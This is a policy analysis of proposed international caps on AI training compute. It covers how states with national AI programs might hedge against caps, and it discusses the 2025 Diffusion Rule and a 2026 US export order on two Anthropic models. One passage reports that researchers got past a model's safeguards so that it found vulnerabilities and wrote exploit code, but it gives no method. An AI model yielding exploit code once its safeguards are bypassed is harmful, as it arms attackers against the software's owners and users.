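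The 40% assumption is also generous. It fits Meta's Llama 3.1, which reached 38 to 43% on H100s according to *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026). But Hernández-Cano and colleagues estimate that, once everything is set up, training the Swiss model Apertus would take 4,096 chips about 90 days, or roughly 2.1 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per chip per second. That is about half the assumed rate. At that rate, 38,000 H100s would need nearly five months to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. Ciarfaglia and colleagues averaged about 21% of peak speed on older chips during the main part of their training.

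A program can exceed a 10²⁴ cap with far fewer chips than this. SK Telecom planned A.X K2 around 512 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips for about 70 days. The company had 16.2 trillion tokens of candidate data, far more than its computing budget and schedule allowed it to use, so it selected the most useful part. Training the same model on all of it would have taken about 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Korea could therefore have used more computing power without first finding more data.

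### What a fixed cap permits as methods improve

Better methods allow more capable models under a fixed cap, as two models in the K2-Horizon family show. The K2 Team trained both on the same data. The first has 32 billion parameters and uses all of them for every token. The second, a mixture of experts, has 36 billion but uses about a seventh as many per token as the first. At the end of the main training stage, the second trailed by only 1.2 to 3.7 percentage points on four standard tests. By the formula, the first took 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the second 6.7 × 10²³, so a 10²⁴ cap would forbid the first and allow the second.

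This also shows that developers would adapt to a cap by adding parameters that are rarely active, which take up memory but add few operations per token. SK Telecom did this without a cap when it raised the number of experts in each of its model's expert layers from 192 to 256 and kept the active parameters at 33 billion. It reports that A.X K2 beats A.X K1 on every test, by more than 30 points on some, with about 15% less compute, though much of the improvement came from better data.

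Sarvam AI's results suggest that a program under the cap can already match an older leading model above it. In the company's own comparison, Sarvam-105B scores slightly higher than the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 on one mathematics competition (88.3 against 87.5) and clearly higher on another. It does worse on graduate-level science questions and on repairing software (45.0 against 57.6). Scher and colleagues' compute figure for DeepSeek-R1 is more than five times the estimate for Sarvam-105B. A developer can choose tests that favor its own model, so the comparison supports little more than the claim that the two models perform similarly in several areas.

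If the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling by two-thirds each year, a model trained at a 10²⁴ cap would match Apertus after about 20 months. States whose past training runs exceeded the cap could therefore regain the same level of ability without breaking it, provided the agreement allowed research into reducing the compute needed.

Some countries would benefit more than others. Developers find better methods by running many small experiments, and a cap on the size of each run doesn't limit how many they can run. The K2 Team, for example, used small models to choose the settings for its large ones. At the 40% rate, a company with a million H100s could complete a 10²² FLOP experiment every 25 seconds, while one with 512 would need almost 14 hours. The leading states could therefore keep finding improvements faster under a uniform cap if the results stayed private, but if researchers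 published them, a small program could use methods it lacked the compute to discover.

Some of the present gains also depend on models that a cap would stop others from building. SK Telecom used its own models and stronger open ones to write training data for A.X K2, and roughly 10 trillion tokens of the K2-Horizon data are also synthetic. The 6ND estimate for a new model leaves out the operations used to write such data and to train the models that wrote it. Under a cap, existing open models could keep supplying data, but better ones might not replace them. Progress at a fixed level of compute could then slow, and a state with private access to a stronger old model would have an advantage in preparing data for new ones.

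### Which states would object at each level

In Scher and colleagues' draft, 10²² FLOP is the threshold above which training runs need approval. Every state in the table would have a reason to object if it were a ban, but even the approval requirement would affect many developers outside national programs. EngGPT2 cost about €500,000 to train at €2 per chip-hour, so a run of 10²² FLOP with the same efficiency would cost less than €90,000, which universities and medium-sized companies can afford. They would object to inspectors, delays and having to disclose their code, even if the authorities approved every run.

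Under a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, Switzerland, the UAE and South Korea would have the clearest grievance, because they could no longer repeat training runs they have already done. The leading states would have to shrink their new runs much more, but they would keep much better old models. India's complaint would be about its plans, because Sarvam-105B could grow by only about 35% before reaching the cap and Sarvam AI intends to train significantly larger models.

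A cap of 10²⁵ FLOP would stop none of the eight models. The European Union uses this figure as a threshold for extra duties on developers, not as a ban. If each country tripled the compute of its largest run in the table every year, Switzerland would reach 10²⁵ in about five months, South Korea in about a year and a half and India in a little over two years. Switzerland might have less room if the rule counted all the training a model had ever received. Apertus and its 2026 upgrade already total about 7.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the formula, which leaves space for three more upgrades the size of the 2026 one.

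A cap of 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in California's 2025 law on frontier AI, would give the national programs another tenfold increase in room. At the same rate of growth, they would reach it in two and a half years starting from Apertus, or four and a half starting from Sarvam-105B. The states with the largest models would have more reason to object to this cap than the national programs, whose main obstacle would be hardware. A single run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about nine months even on all 10,752 chips of Alps, the public supercomputer on which the Swiss trained Apertus, running at 40% of peak speed. A state in this position should care more about whether the treaty lets it buy chips than about whether the treaty permits the run.

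## When a national program pays off as a hedge

A government that fears a cap would make its second rank permanent can spend more on its national model before any treaty exists. The money is well spent only if the program would improve the country's position under a cap or help in some other bad future. Nuclear weapons researchers have studied a similar choice for decades, because many countries could have built a bomb but did not decide to.

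### Nuclear hedging and its counterparts in AI

Levite, in *Never Say Never Again* (Winter 2002–03), described nuclear hedging as a national strategy between pursuing nuclear weapons and giving them up. He used it to help explain why the dozens of nuclear states predicted in the 1960s never appeared. Eisenstadt, in *Iran's Nuclear Hedging Strategy* (2023), cites Levite and defines hedging as "pursuing, maintaining, or appearing to maintain a viable option" to produce nuclear weapons with domestic capabilities. He also describes hedging as latency, the ability to build the weapon, plus intent.

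Outsiders can often see a state's latent capability but not its intent. According to *The Nuclear Fuel Cycle and the Proliferation “Danger Zone”* (2020), 31 countries had some capacity to enrich uranium or reprocess plutonium between 1939 and 2012, yet only nine have nuclear weapons. Levite (2019) urged researchers to consider other explanations for activity that looks like weapons work. A national AI data centre is even weaker evidence of intent because it has many ordinary uses.

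Narang (2017), in *Strategies of Nuclear Proliferation*, treats hedging as one of four ways to approach the bomb, along with sprinting, hiding, and pursuing it under a great power's protection. His 2022 book *Seeking the Bomb* divides hedging into three types, which Shaw (2022) explains in a review, *Nuclear Proliferation Is Nuclear Strategy*. The type depends on whether the state faces an acute threat, whether a great power has formally guaranteed its security, and whether its politicians agree on wanting the bomb.

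| Type of hedging | When Narang expects it | Position on the bomb | A counterpart in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | No acute threat | "explicitly not now, but implicitly not never" | A country trains modest models for ordinary reasons and keeps the staff and chips that a larger run would need |
| Insurance | Acute threat, with a great power's guarantee | Not now, but later if a stated event happens | A country relies on foreign models and prepares to train its own if the supplier cuts it off |
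| Hard | Acute threat, no guarantee, no domestic consensus | "explicitly not now, but explicitly not never" | A country without a dependable supplier gets ready for a very large run, but its politicians have not agreed to pay for it |

An insurance hedge can also be a bargaining tool. Narang finds that Washington reaffirmed its protection of Japan whenever Japanese leaders hinted at building a bomb. The hints worked because the United States did not want a nuclear-armed Japan. A hint that Japan might train a larger language model would achieve much less today, since American firms could sell it the chips. The same hint would be more effective if Washington were trying to maintain a compute cap, because another large developer would make that harder.

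The comparison with nuclear hedging would fail if an AI treaty rewarded states for having trained a large model by a cut-off date. In MIT's *A look at how countries go nuclear*, Narang says that hedgers "put the pieces in place to exercise the option quickly". A nuclear hedger can stop there and keep the option for decades. Under such a treaty, a state that stopped just short of the required model size would get no reward. It would have to finish the model in time, which is closer to sprinting.

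Some governments hedge by waiting. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) describes delay as a strategy of South Korea, Singapore and India, which try to keep access to both American and Chinese technology. An early commitment could tie them to the wrong technology, rules or ally. Waiting requires little spending, but it offers poor protection against caps that fix each state's position on a set date.

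### What a program could buy

A national program could secure a favoured status for its state if an AI treaty reserved that status for states that had completed a training run of a certain size by a set date. The NPT has a similar rule for states that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. For research purposes, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) defines a middle power partly as a jurisdiction where no developer had trained a model at the frontier by 30 July 2026, and it takes its frontier threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP from California's law. If a treaty adopted that line, all twenty jurisdictions would be in the lower class. Switzerland would have needed about 15 times the compute it used for Apertus to be in the upper one. However, neither Miotti nor Scher and colleagues propose votes or exemptions for states that have trained a large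 model by a given date.

Grandfathering would let the state keep the models and chips it already had. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, everyone could also keep using existing open-weight models. A national model would therefore be worth only what it added to the best downloadable model, such as a better command of the national language. Chips are more valuable because they can run any permitted model, and they would become scarcer if the treaty restricted production. But a chip is useful for only a few years, so this benefit would fade unless the state could buy replacements.

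A program would also help a state resume training if the agreement collapsed. Finke reports that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, and that the fastest plan for a gigawatt-scale one allows 12. A state with a working data centre and an experienced team would save at least several months. It might still fall behind immediately, because the leading states are the most likely to have AI systems that can automate AI research. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) warns that a state with such systems could break out of a halt very quickly, even with limited compute, and suggests that countries might have to delete the systems.

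The last benefit is a fallback if a foreign government cuts off access, as the American government briefly did in June 2026. A national model's value as a fallback depends on the alternatives. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) argues that all but a handful of states can only partly build sovereign capability. It recommends a mix of negotiated access guarantees, open-weight models, domestic hardware to run models, and capability pooled with neighbouring countries. Much of this protection requires no national training run.

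*How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy and two co-authors, 2026) calls the gap between the best systems and open or cheap alternatives the "frontier premium". If the premium is small, a country that loses access to the best systems can download a substitute. If it is very large, a national model far behind the frontier will replace little of what the country has lost. Training a model domestically would be most useful if good open models became scarce. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (2025) considers this possible, because serious misuse could lead even China to release fewer of them.

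### A simple test

These benefits can be weighed against the cost. In its simplest form, the test covers only favoured status and the fallback. A state should build if

p·q·G + a·S > C

The values below are illustrative and are not estimates for any country.

| Symbol | Meaning | Illustrative value |
|---|---|---|
| p | Chance of a cap | 0.1 |
| q | Chance that the program secures a better status under the cap | 0.05 |
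| G | Gain from that status | $500 billion |
| a | Chance of access denial | 0.3 |
| S | Value of the fallback if access denial happens | $20 billion |
| C | Cost of the program beyond what the state would spend anyway | $5 billion |

If better status added 1% to the output of a $2 trillion economy for 25 years, the gain would be $500 billion, without discounting later years. With these values, the status motive is worth 0.1 × 0.05 × $500 billion = $2.5 billion, and the fallback motive is worth 0.3 × $20 billion = $6 billion. The program costs $5 billion, which the status motive alone does not justify. The fallback motive does, so this government would build even if it were certain that no cap would come.

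Fear of a cap would change the decision only if the fallback were worth between $2.5 billion and $5 billion. If the chance of access denial were 0.2, for example, the fallback would be worth $4 billion. Neither the fallback nor the hedge against a cap would then justify the program alone, but their combined value of $6.5 billion would. A government in that position could truthfully give either motive as the reason for its program.

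The calculation should include a separate term for the ability to resume training. Suppose an agreed cap has a 40% chance of collapsing, and a quick restart would then be worth $20 billion. This adds 0.1 × 0.4 × $20 billion = $0.8 billion, too little to change the result. Grandfathered chips and models could be added in the same way.

The value of q is the easiest to get wrong. It measures the difference the program makes to whether a state gets a seat. A state that would get a seat anyway because it controls part of the chip supply chain should set q at zero, and so should one whose program can't reach the line in time. Similarly, S should include only the value the program adds beyond cheaper protection. If open-weight models running on domestic chips would provide $15 billion of the $20 billion, S falls to $5 billion and the fallback motive to $1.5 billion. The program would then fail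 the test even with the status motive included.

But governments don't always go by average outcomes. People buy fire insurance even though the premiums exceed the average loss, because a fire would ruin them. A government that regards permanent inferiority as a similar disaster might count the status motive at twice its average value, or $5 billion, which would just equal the cost of the program.

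### When the status motive is enough

With a 10% chance of a cap, the status motive justifies a cost of $5 billion only if q·G is more than $50 billion. The next table gives p·q·G in billions of dollars.

| Chance of securing better status (q) | G = $100 billion | G = $500 billion | G = $1 trillion | G = $2 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| 5% | 0.5 | 2.5 | 5 | 10 |
| 10% | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
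| 20% | 2 | 10 | 20 | 40 |

If G stays at $500 billion, the hedge breaks even when q is 10%. If q stays at 5%, G has to reach $1 trillion. Someone who expects AI to transform the economy could easily set G higher than that, while someone who sees AI as an ordinary technology would set it much lower.

A lower cost can also reverse the result. A government that would build most of the program anyway, for its industry or its language, might pay only $2 billion extra to make it large enough for a future treaty. The status motive, worth $2.5 billion, would then be enough to justify the extra spending. The prospect of a cap might therefore influence the size of a program without being the reason it exists.

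Small models pass the test far too easily. SK Telecom planned to use 512 chips for 70 days on A.X K2, or about 860,000 chip-hours. Even at $10 per chip-hour, the chips would cost under $9 million. If p is 0.1 and G is $500 billion, a one-in-5,000 chance of better status would justify that expense. Nobody can distinguish so small a chance from zero, so this kind of calculation should not persuade a finance ministry.

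A government that wants status could also spend the money on gaining control of a chokepoint in the AI supply chain rather than on a model. Winter-Levy and his co-authors argue that such control is valuable in almost every future, and most valuable where AI poses the greatest risks to middle powers. AI Frontiers adds that if the leading states restrict access for security reasons, their partners will have to be trustworthy as well as indispensable, which would mean running secure data centres, enforcing export controls and protecting model weights from theft. If $5 billion spent this way gave a country a 15% chance of better status, the spending would be worth $7.5 billion under the same formula.

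### How separate hedges can prevent a cap

Each government can reason correctly about its own program, and all of them can still end up worse off. Suppose 20 states each value a cap at $200 billion because it would lower the risk of a catastrophe. Each new program reduces the chance of a cap by a quarter of a percentage point, so the chance falls from 10% to 5% if all 20 states build one. The other values are the same as in the illustrative test. The expected results for each state, in billions of dollars, are as follows.

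| Choice of this state | The other 19 don't build | The other 19 build |
|---|---|---|
| Don't build | 20.0 | 10.5 |
| Build | 22.9 | 12.3 |

Building is better in both columns, so every state builds and gets $12.3 billion. If none built, each would get $20 billion. Each program makes a cap less likely, but most of the resulting loss falls on other countries, so no single government has enough reason to hold back.

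If there is no danger of being denied access to foreign models (a = 0), a state that builds gets $6 billion less in both columns, so not building becomes the better choice whatever the others do. The chance of a cap stays at 10%. In this example, dependable access to foreign models protects a future cap more than any promise about votes or status.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) gives a reason to think that national programs make agreements harder to keep. Gan models two countries, a leader and a follower that starts six months behind. The follower progresses through its own research and by picking up what the leader already knows. If the leader halts and the follower keeps going, the follower catches up in 12 months. With as much computing power as the leader, it would need only 4.4 months. The leader would then have much less time to notice secret training and respond, so deterring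 such training would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

In Gan's model, two countries can sustain a pause only while monitoring costs no more than either of them gains from cooperating. Their computing power keeps growing during the pause, which makes secret training faster and the necessary monitoring more expensive. In his main example, cooperation is sustainable for 18.9 months. If monitoring costs twice as much, cooperation isn't sustainable even at the start. The inputs are illustrative and the model has only one follower, but 20 national programs would give inspectors many more places to watch, which would make monitoring more expensive.

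A hedging state that stayed outside the agreement could also give members a legal argument for leaving. International law sometimes lets a state withdraw from a treaty after a fundamental and unforeseen change of circumstances. Finke thinks one likely case is a non-member gaining a realistic chance to develop more advanced AI than the members have.

### Announcing a cut-off date

Announcing a cut-off date in advance could prompt the buildup the treaty is meant to prevent. Before any announcement, a government doesn't know whether there will be a line, where it will be or when it will apply, so q is low. Suppose negotiators then announce that in 18 months, states with a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP will get permanent seats. The chance of a cap might rise to 50%, and so might the chance that a country with enough chips could qualify. The status motive would then rise from $2.5 billion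 to 0.5 × 0.5 × $500 billion = $125 billion, or 25 times the cost of the program.

Eighteen months could also be enough time to act, at least for a country that can build a data centre nearly as fast as the fastest builders. The rush would come from countries close to the line. Countries with no chance of reaching it would have a q of zero, and some might abandon programs whose only purpose was status.

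Negotiators could choose a cutoff date that has already passed, as they did for the NPT, whose cutoff was more than a year old when the treaty opened for signature in 1968. That prevents a rush to build once the date is known, but a government that expects a past date has a reason to build before any talks begin. A treaty could avoid the problem by basing votes on something that a training run can't change. The version of the agreement published with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* does this for its ten elected council seats.

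### Why a state far behind might want a cap

A country with little chance of catching up may gain from a cap, because the leaders would have to stop too. If a leader quadruples its training compute each year and a follower triples its own, a ratio of 100 to 1 becomes about 1,800 to 1 in ten years. A uniform cap would stop that ratio from growing. It would also make the follower safer from an accident with a foreign model, and would rule out few training runs that the follower could have afforded.

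This is a strong argument against opposing a cap, but a government still has reason to seek better status under one. In the payoff test, G is the difference between a good and a bad position once a cap exists. A government can prefer a bad position under a cap to no cap at all and still fund a program to get a good one. It would be acting against its own interest only if the program made the cap much less likely.

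A government might answer that a growing gap can still be closed one day, but a permanent cap would end the attempt. Winter-Levy and his co-authors point out that Taiwan would be worse off today if it had not invested in semiconductors in the early 1980s, as would China if it had not built electric vehicle infrastructure in the 2010s. A cap would rule out a similar investment in very large models. This is a good answer for a country with a serious chance of changing the trend, as South Korea may have. For most countries the chance is tiny, and the longer a cap lasted, the larger the gap it would spare them.

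The gap also stops growing only if the rule covers everything that widens it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) examines mechanisms in AI chips that would let countries verify how others use them. It points out that under a cap on training compute, a state with more chips could still run more AI research assistants, find better methods faster and use them to build still better assistants. A ban on such research would prevent this, but it could also cut off what followers learn from leaders, which accounts for 81% of the follower's initial progress in Gan's example.

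Small states would also depend on others for enforcement. If a leading state trained a larger model in secret, a country without inspectors might never know, and a country without chips could do little about it. The leaders could also end the arrangement lawfully, since the draft by Scher and colleagues lets the United States and China raise the ceiling by themselves. A follower that had welcomed the cap because it kept the gap from widening would have no vote on that decision.

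A national model would not solve this problem, because owning one gives a country no power over training elsewhere. The paper on hardware guarantees describes a more direct remedy, in which each bloc of participating states could disable much of the others' AI computing power through operating licences. If the leading states accepted it and the mechanism worked, a country with very few chips could help enforce the cap against them.

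## What governments' words and conduct show about their motives

South Korea's science minister wrote in September 2026 that the country "cannot afford" to slow down its AI development, according to The Korea Times' *Korea cannot afford to slow down AI development* (2026). He might have written that because he feared a cap would keep his country in second place, feared losing access to American models, or wanted Korean companies to sell AI. A national program fits all of these motives, so to tell them apart we have to look at the reasons officials give, when they act, what they buy and what they ask of other governments.

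### What would count as evidence

An official text that named a future cap as a reason for a program would be nearly conclusive evidence that the program is a hedge. A rise in spending soon after a serious cap proposal would be weaker evidence, because something else may have prompted it. Diplomatic objections to a cap are the hardest to interpret, because a government that is building for the sake of its industry will also oppose any limit that gets in the way. Its objection would then be a result of the program and would not show that the program began as a hedge.

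Fear of access denial should leave different traces from fear of a treaty.

| Where to look | A government that fears access denial | A government that fears a treaty cap |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons given | Export controls and unreliable suppliers | A future limit on training, or exclusion from a council |
| Timing | New plans after a cut-off | New plans after a cap proposal or the start of talks |
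| Spending | Models and computers that can keep services running at home | One very large training run before a likely cut-off date, or a chip industry |
| Requests to other states | Guaranteed access | Votes, exemptions or an expiry date |

A government's silence about a cap is weaker evidence of its motives than a statement would be. Ministers have little reason to cite a treaty that exists only in researchers' drafts, and a minister who did expect a cap might not want to say that he was building compute before it took effect. Silence is stronger evidence when an official is publicly arguing against a slowdown, because the risk of being permanently held in second rank would be an obvious argument to use.

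### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the US Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into three tiers by how freely they could buy advanced AI chips. The top tier was the United States and 18 partners, including South Korea, Japan, France and the United Kingdom, which could buy them with few restrictions. The bottom tier was China, Russia and other countries under US arms embargoes, which could buy almost none.

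All other countries were in the middle tier, including India, the UAE, Switzerland and more than half the members of the European Union. Through 2027, each could generally import the equivalent of about 50,000 H100 chips, or twice that if its government signed an agreement with Washington. Small orders didn't count towards the limit, and approved data-centre companies had separate allowances. The rule also required licences to export the parameters of closed models trained with 10²⁶ or more operations.

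For the middle tier, this was close to a compute cap with an exemption for the leader, though no treaty was involved. It limited each country's national stock of chips for three years, while American companies could keep buying for their data centres at home. The limit would still have left room for large training runs, since 50,000 H100s at 40% of peak speed would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about 58 days.

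The European Commission objected at once and argued that the whole EU should be able to buy American chips without limits. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, two days before companies would have had to comply with most of it. One of the Commerce Department's reasons was that the rule would have downgraded dozens of countries to second-tier status. Later that week, the United States and the UAE announced plans for a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi.

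The rule gives the clearest case of governments reacting to a formal ranking in AI, because it named the countries in each class. The Commission demanded chips but did not ask for a vote on future limits. The UAE got out of the middle tier through a deal with its supplier, which gave it far more computing power and made it more dependent on American hardware.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

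The denial of June 2026 concerned models, and it did take effect. The American company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was released for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of partners to help them defend computer systems. Researchers at Amazon then got around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

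On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a private letter. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that it required the company to get permission before giving any foreign national, in any country, access to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Because the company could not reliably check nationality in real time, it suspended both models for all users, including Americans. Its other models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

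Anthropic disputed how serious the flaw was. In its tests, several less capable models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. The company stood to benefit from that result. It also trained a new filter that it says blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again, while foreign partners still had to wait. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and access returned on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

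OpenAI was about to release GPT-5.6 at the time. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said on 26 June that the government had asked the company to start with a preview for partners the administration had approved. OpenAI complied but said that such oversight "should not become the long-term default", according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026). Winter-Levy and his co-authors say more bluntly that the government barred a public release, and note that it later lifted this restriction too.

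The order came less than two weeks after Anthropic announced that it was extending an earlier version of Mythos to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. It made no distinction between allies and adversaries. South Korea and France had been in the top tier under the Diffusion Rule, but in June 2026 their citizens lost access on the same day and the same terms as everyone else's, so an alliance with the United States no longer looked like adequate protection.

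### Responses in Seoul, Brussels and New Delhi

South Korea's response was the most concrete. Within days, Sung Kim, head of the Korean developer Upstage, told reporters that countries which control the basic technology can cut off access at any time, and that Korea should become as self-reliant as it can. His company was competing for government support, so it stood to gain from that advice. But Park (2026) reports in *Why South Korea is racing to build a sovereign AI model* that the government had similar fears over access to foreign models, which sped up its push to control the systems that defend the country's critical infrastructure.

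The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, announced on 16 July that Korea would have its own cybersecurity model by the end of the year, built by training an existing national model on security data. He conceded that Korea's sovereign AI was not yet good enough to deal with attacks that use generative AI, and again urged the country to consider a frontier model on a par with Mythos in the long run (*Korea to launch sovereign AI for cybersecurity this year*, Korea Times, 2026). At the end of August, Ha Jung-woo, the new vice chairman of the presidential council on AI strategy, warned that export controls on the best models could return at any time. He cited the June order as the reason to keep building (Nam, *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks*, 2026).

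In Europe, the order mostly strengthened an existing argument. The Dong-Ilbo's *Who controls access to AI?* (2026) reports that the European Commission called it a clear example of why Europe needs more technological sovereignty, and that the former French prime minister Édouard Philippe said others can disconnect infrastructure they control at any moment. The Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, warned about depending on a handful of AI tools.

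India turned to the United States, its supplier, for assurances. An editorial in The New Indian Express urged Narendra Modi to seek a guarantee from Donald Trump that Washington could not disrupt technology partnerships overnight. By 26 June, New Delhi was saying that Washington had pledged continued access, according to Seth (2026), in *US assures India over AI ‘kill switch’ as ‘Pax Silica’ expands*. Pax Silica is an American-led group of countries for strengthening AI supply chains. A government that fears being denied access would be expected to seek such a pledge, but the pledge would not help it under a treaty cap.

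These responses changed plans more visibly than budgets. Reports of the announcements gave no sum for either Bae's cybersecurity model or the European Commission's later promise of more computing power. The IndiaAI Mission, the Indian government's main AI program, has an outlay of about $1.25 billion, but the cabinet approved it in 2024, two years before the order. The order did give officials a recent and vivid reason for spending they already wanted, but it would be too strong to say that it caused a wave of new spending.

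### The comparison with 1974

The director of a security and technology centre at the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, called the order "déjà vu" in Deccan Herald. After India's nuclear test in 1974, supplier countries set up the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and other export-control regimes followed. He argues that each denial eventually pushed India to develop the technology itself, and that the case for an Indian sovereign AI has rarely been clearer. In South Korea, a column in The Dong-A Ilbo compared the order to the American export controls on the Chinese company Huawei in 2019. Companies in allied countries had to stop supplying Huawei then, whereas now the allies themselves might be cut off.

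Both comparisons are with export controls, so they are evidence that governments fear being denied access. But the Indian one also shows how that fear could overlap with fear of a treaty. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, members would normally refuse to sell AI chips to countries outside the agreement, so a country that declined to sign would first experience the cap as a refusal to supply it. Preparing for export controls would therefore partly prepare such a country for a treaty too, especially if it can make its own chips.

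An editorial in The New Indian Express came closest to the language of permanent inferiority. It warned that the rest of the world could end up with "second-tier technologies and delayed access" and wrote of a new hierarchy of nations. The fear of a lasting second rank is therefore real and public, but the feared cause is that Washington and Beijing will keep their best models to themselves. They could do that without any compute cap, while training larger models every year.

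### What the programs are for

Governments choose reasons that sound good to voters and investors, so their stated aims are imperfect evidence, but they can be compared with what a program does. India is the easiest case to check. *No reason for India to slow AI push, focus is on applications* (Business Standard, 2026) reports IT ministry officials saying that the intention from the beginning was not necessarily to build frontier models, but to build applications and models that work for India's people. India's AI mission supports 20 model projects, 12 of them large language models and 8 small ones. Kumari's *Why India needs to keep its AI push going* describes projects in areas including speech, video, health care and Indian languages.

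The way India distributes computing time fits that account. By July 2026 the government had approved 237 projects and allocated 9.3 million GPU-hours, an average of about 39,000 hours per project. On H100s at 40% of peak speed, the average share would provide about 5.7 × 10²² FLOP, less than a tenth of what training Sarvam-105B took. All the hours together would provide about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, enough in principle to put one model past a line at 10²⁵, but India spread them over hundreds of projects. A single run would have been very hard to organise because the chips are scattered, but a government that expected a cut-off date would at least have tried to concentrate its resources.

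South Korea's program looks more like insurance. The government launched a competition in 2025 to identify national AI champions and supports the developers with chips. Four companies were left by June 2026, and the government expected to choose two winners by early 2027. Business Standard's *Restrictions on Anthropic underscore need for sovereign AI* reports that the program is meant to ensure Korea can keep developing advanced models whatever foreign governments or suppliers do. That aim is explicitly about access, and it predates the June order. Prestige plays a part too. When Bae announced the cybersecurity model, he said that an international agency had ranked Korea third in AI competitiveness and that he wanted it to be second.

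Prestige is even more prominent in the UAE. The first objective in its *National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence 2031* is to build the country's reputation as a destination for AI. The strategy dates from the late 2010s, several years before Miotti proposed his compute cap, so the original decision to pursue AI can't have been a reaction to that kind of proposal. The date is weaker evidence about the motives behind the Emirati models of 2026, because a government can acquire new motives as a program grows.

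The Swiss developers had different aims. The paper on Apertus by Hernández-Cano and colleagues presents the model as a response to two weaknesses of existing open models: many of their developers paid too little attention to the rights of the owners of the training data, and the models served most languages poorly. The team published its data and methods as well as the parameters. A country that wanted an advantage over others under a cap would have had a reason to keep all three private.

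The European Union's aims have changed. In 2025, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen described European AI as essential to Europe's future independence. In September 2026, she told the European Parliament that "we do not need to be the ones who develop the frontier technology" to get the most value from it. Soares and Jahangir (2026), in *What Von der Leyen’s State of the Union Means for Europe’s Tech*, call this a major shift. She still wanted European AI capabilities, particularly for national security, but most of her examples involved using AI in factories, hospitals, farming and energy grids.

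Chip sellers have encouraged sovereign AI programs. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a summit in Dubai in 2024 that every country needs to produce its own intelligence, and in 2025 the company expected more than $20 billion in annual revenue from sovereign AI. This promotion helps explain why so many programs begin with an order for hardware. It explains little about why programs differ, since Nvidia has the same reason to sell to every government. It also doesn't explain the Korean government's particular worry about foreign models, which Nvidia could relieve only in part because its own chips are subject to American export controls.

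Of the five programs, South Korea's is the strongest evidence that fear of exclusion is a motive, specifically exclusion by a foreign supplier or government. India and Switzerland put more weight on language and public use, the UAE on reputation and industry, and the EU on both security and economic gain. All five would have had reasons to build even if nobody had proposed a compute cap.

### Replies to the calls for a slowdown

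On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow the growth of frontier capabilities so that safety work could catch up. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported him. This was a much better test of governments' fears than a researcher's draft treaty, because the people asking for restraint ran leading companies.

Bae replied four days later in a post titled to say that AI needs responsible speed, not speed control. He argued that slowing down means something different for the leaders than for a country that still has to catch up and find new markets. He warned that the gap between countries with frontier models and those without could spread from technology to industry, national security and future growth. He did not dismiss the risks, and 안 (2026), in *배경훈 부총리 "AI에 필요한 건 '속도조절'이 아니라 '속도책임'*, quotes another part of the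 post, where he asks for working brakes as well as a firm foot on the accelerator.

Of the official statements from these weeks, Bae's comes closest to the claim that states build to escape permanent second-rank status. A Korean negotiator could use his reasoning against a uniform cap almost word for word. But Bae was defending an existing program against a request to slow down, and he did not say that Korea should build because a limit was coming. Expecting a cap would also have been a reason to hurry, but the reasons he gave for speed were catching up and new markets.

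In the same September post, Bae promised to prepare a frontier model project, in addition to the national foundation models and the cybersecurity model. He had already raised the idea by July, in response to attacks that use AI and shortly after Washington restricted Mythos 5. This sequence suggests that security concerns and denial of access, not Amodei's call, prompted Korea to aim for the frontier.

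Von der Leyen, speaking on the same day as Bae, took nearly the opposite position. She said that if the people developing the technology are clear that it is time to slow down, "then we should be too". Business Standard's *EU president backs AI slowdown, to invite frontier labs for talks* (2026) reports that she planned to invite the main companies to discuss how the EU could support their efforts. She also announced joint work with Canada, the United Kingdom and others on evaluating and verifying advanced models. Help Net Security's *Self-improving AI should slow down, von der Leyen tells EU lawmakers* (2026) notes that in the same speech she said the EU must increase its computing power.

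Her speech shows that a government can want both a slowdown at the frontier and more capacity at home without seeing a conflict. It is weaker evidence that the EU would accept a cap, because the companies she wanted to slow down were mostly American, and Europe would gain ground on them as they slowed. A treaty that also limited European training runs would force her to choose between the two aims.

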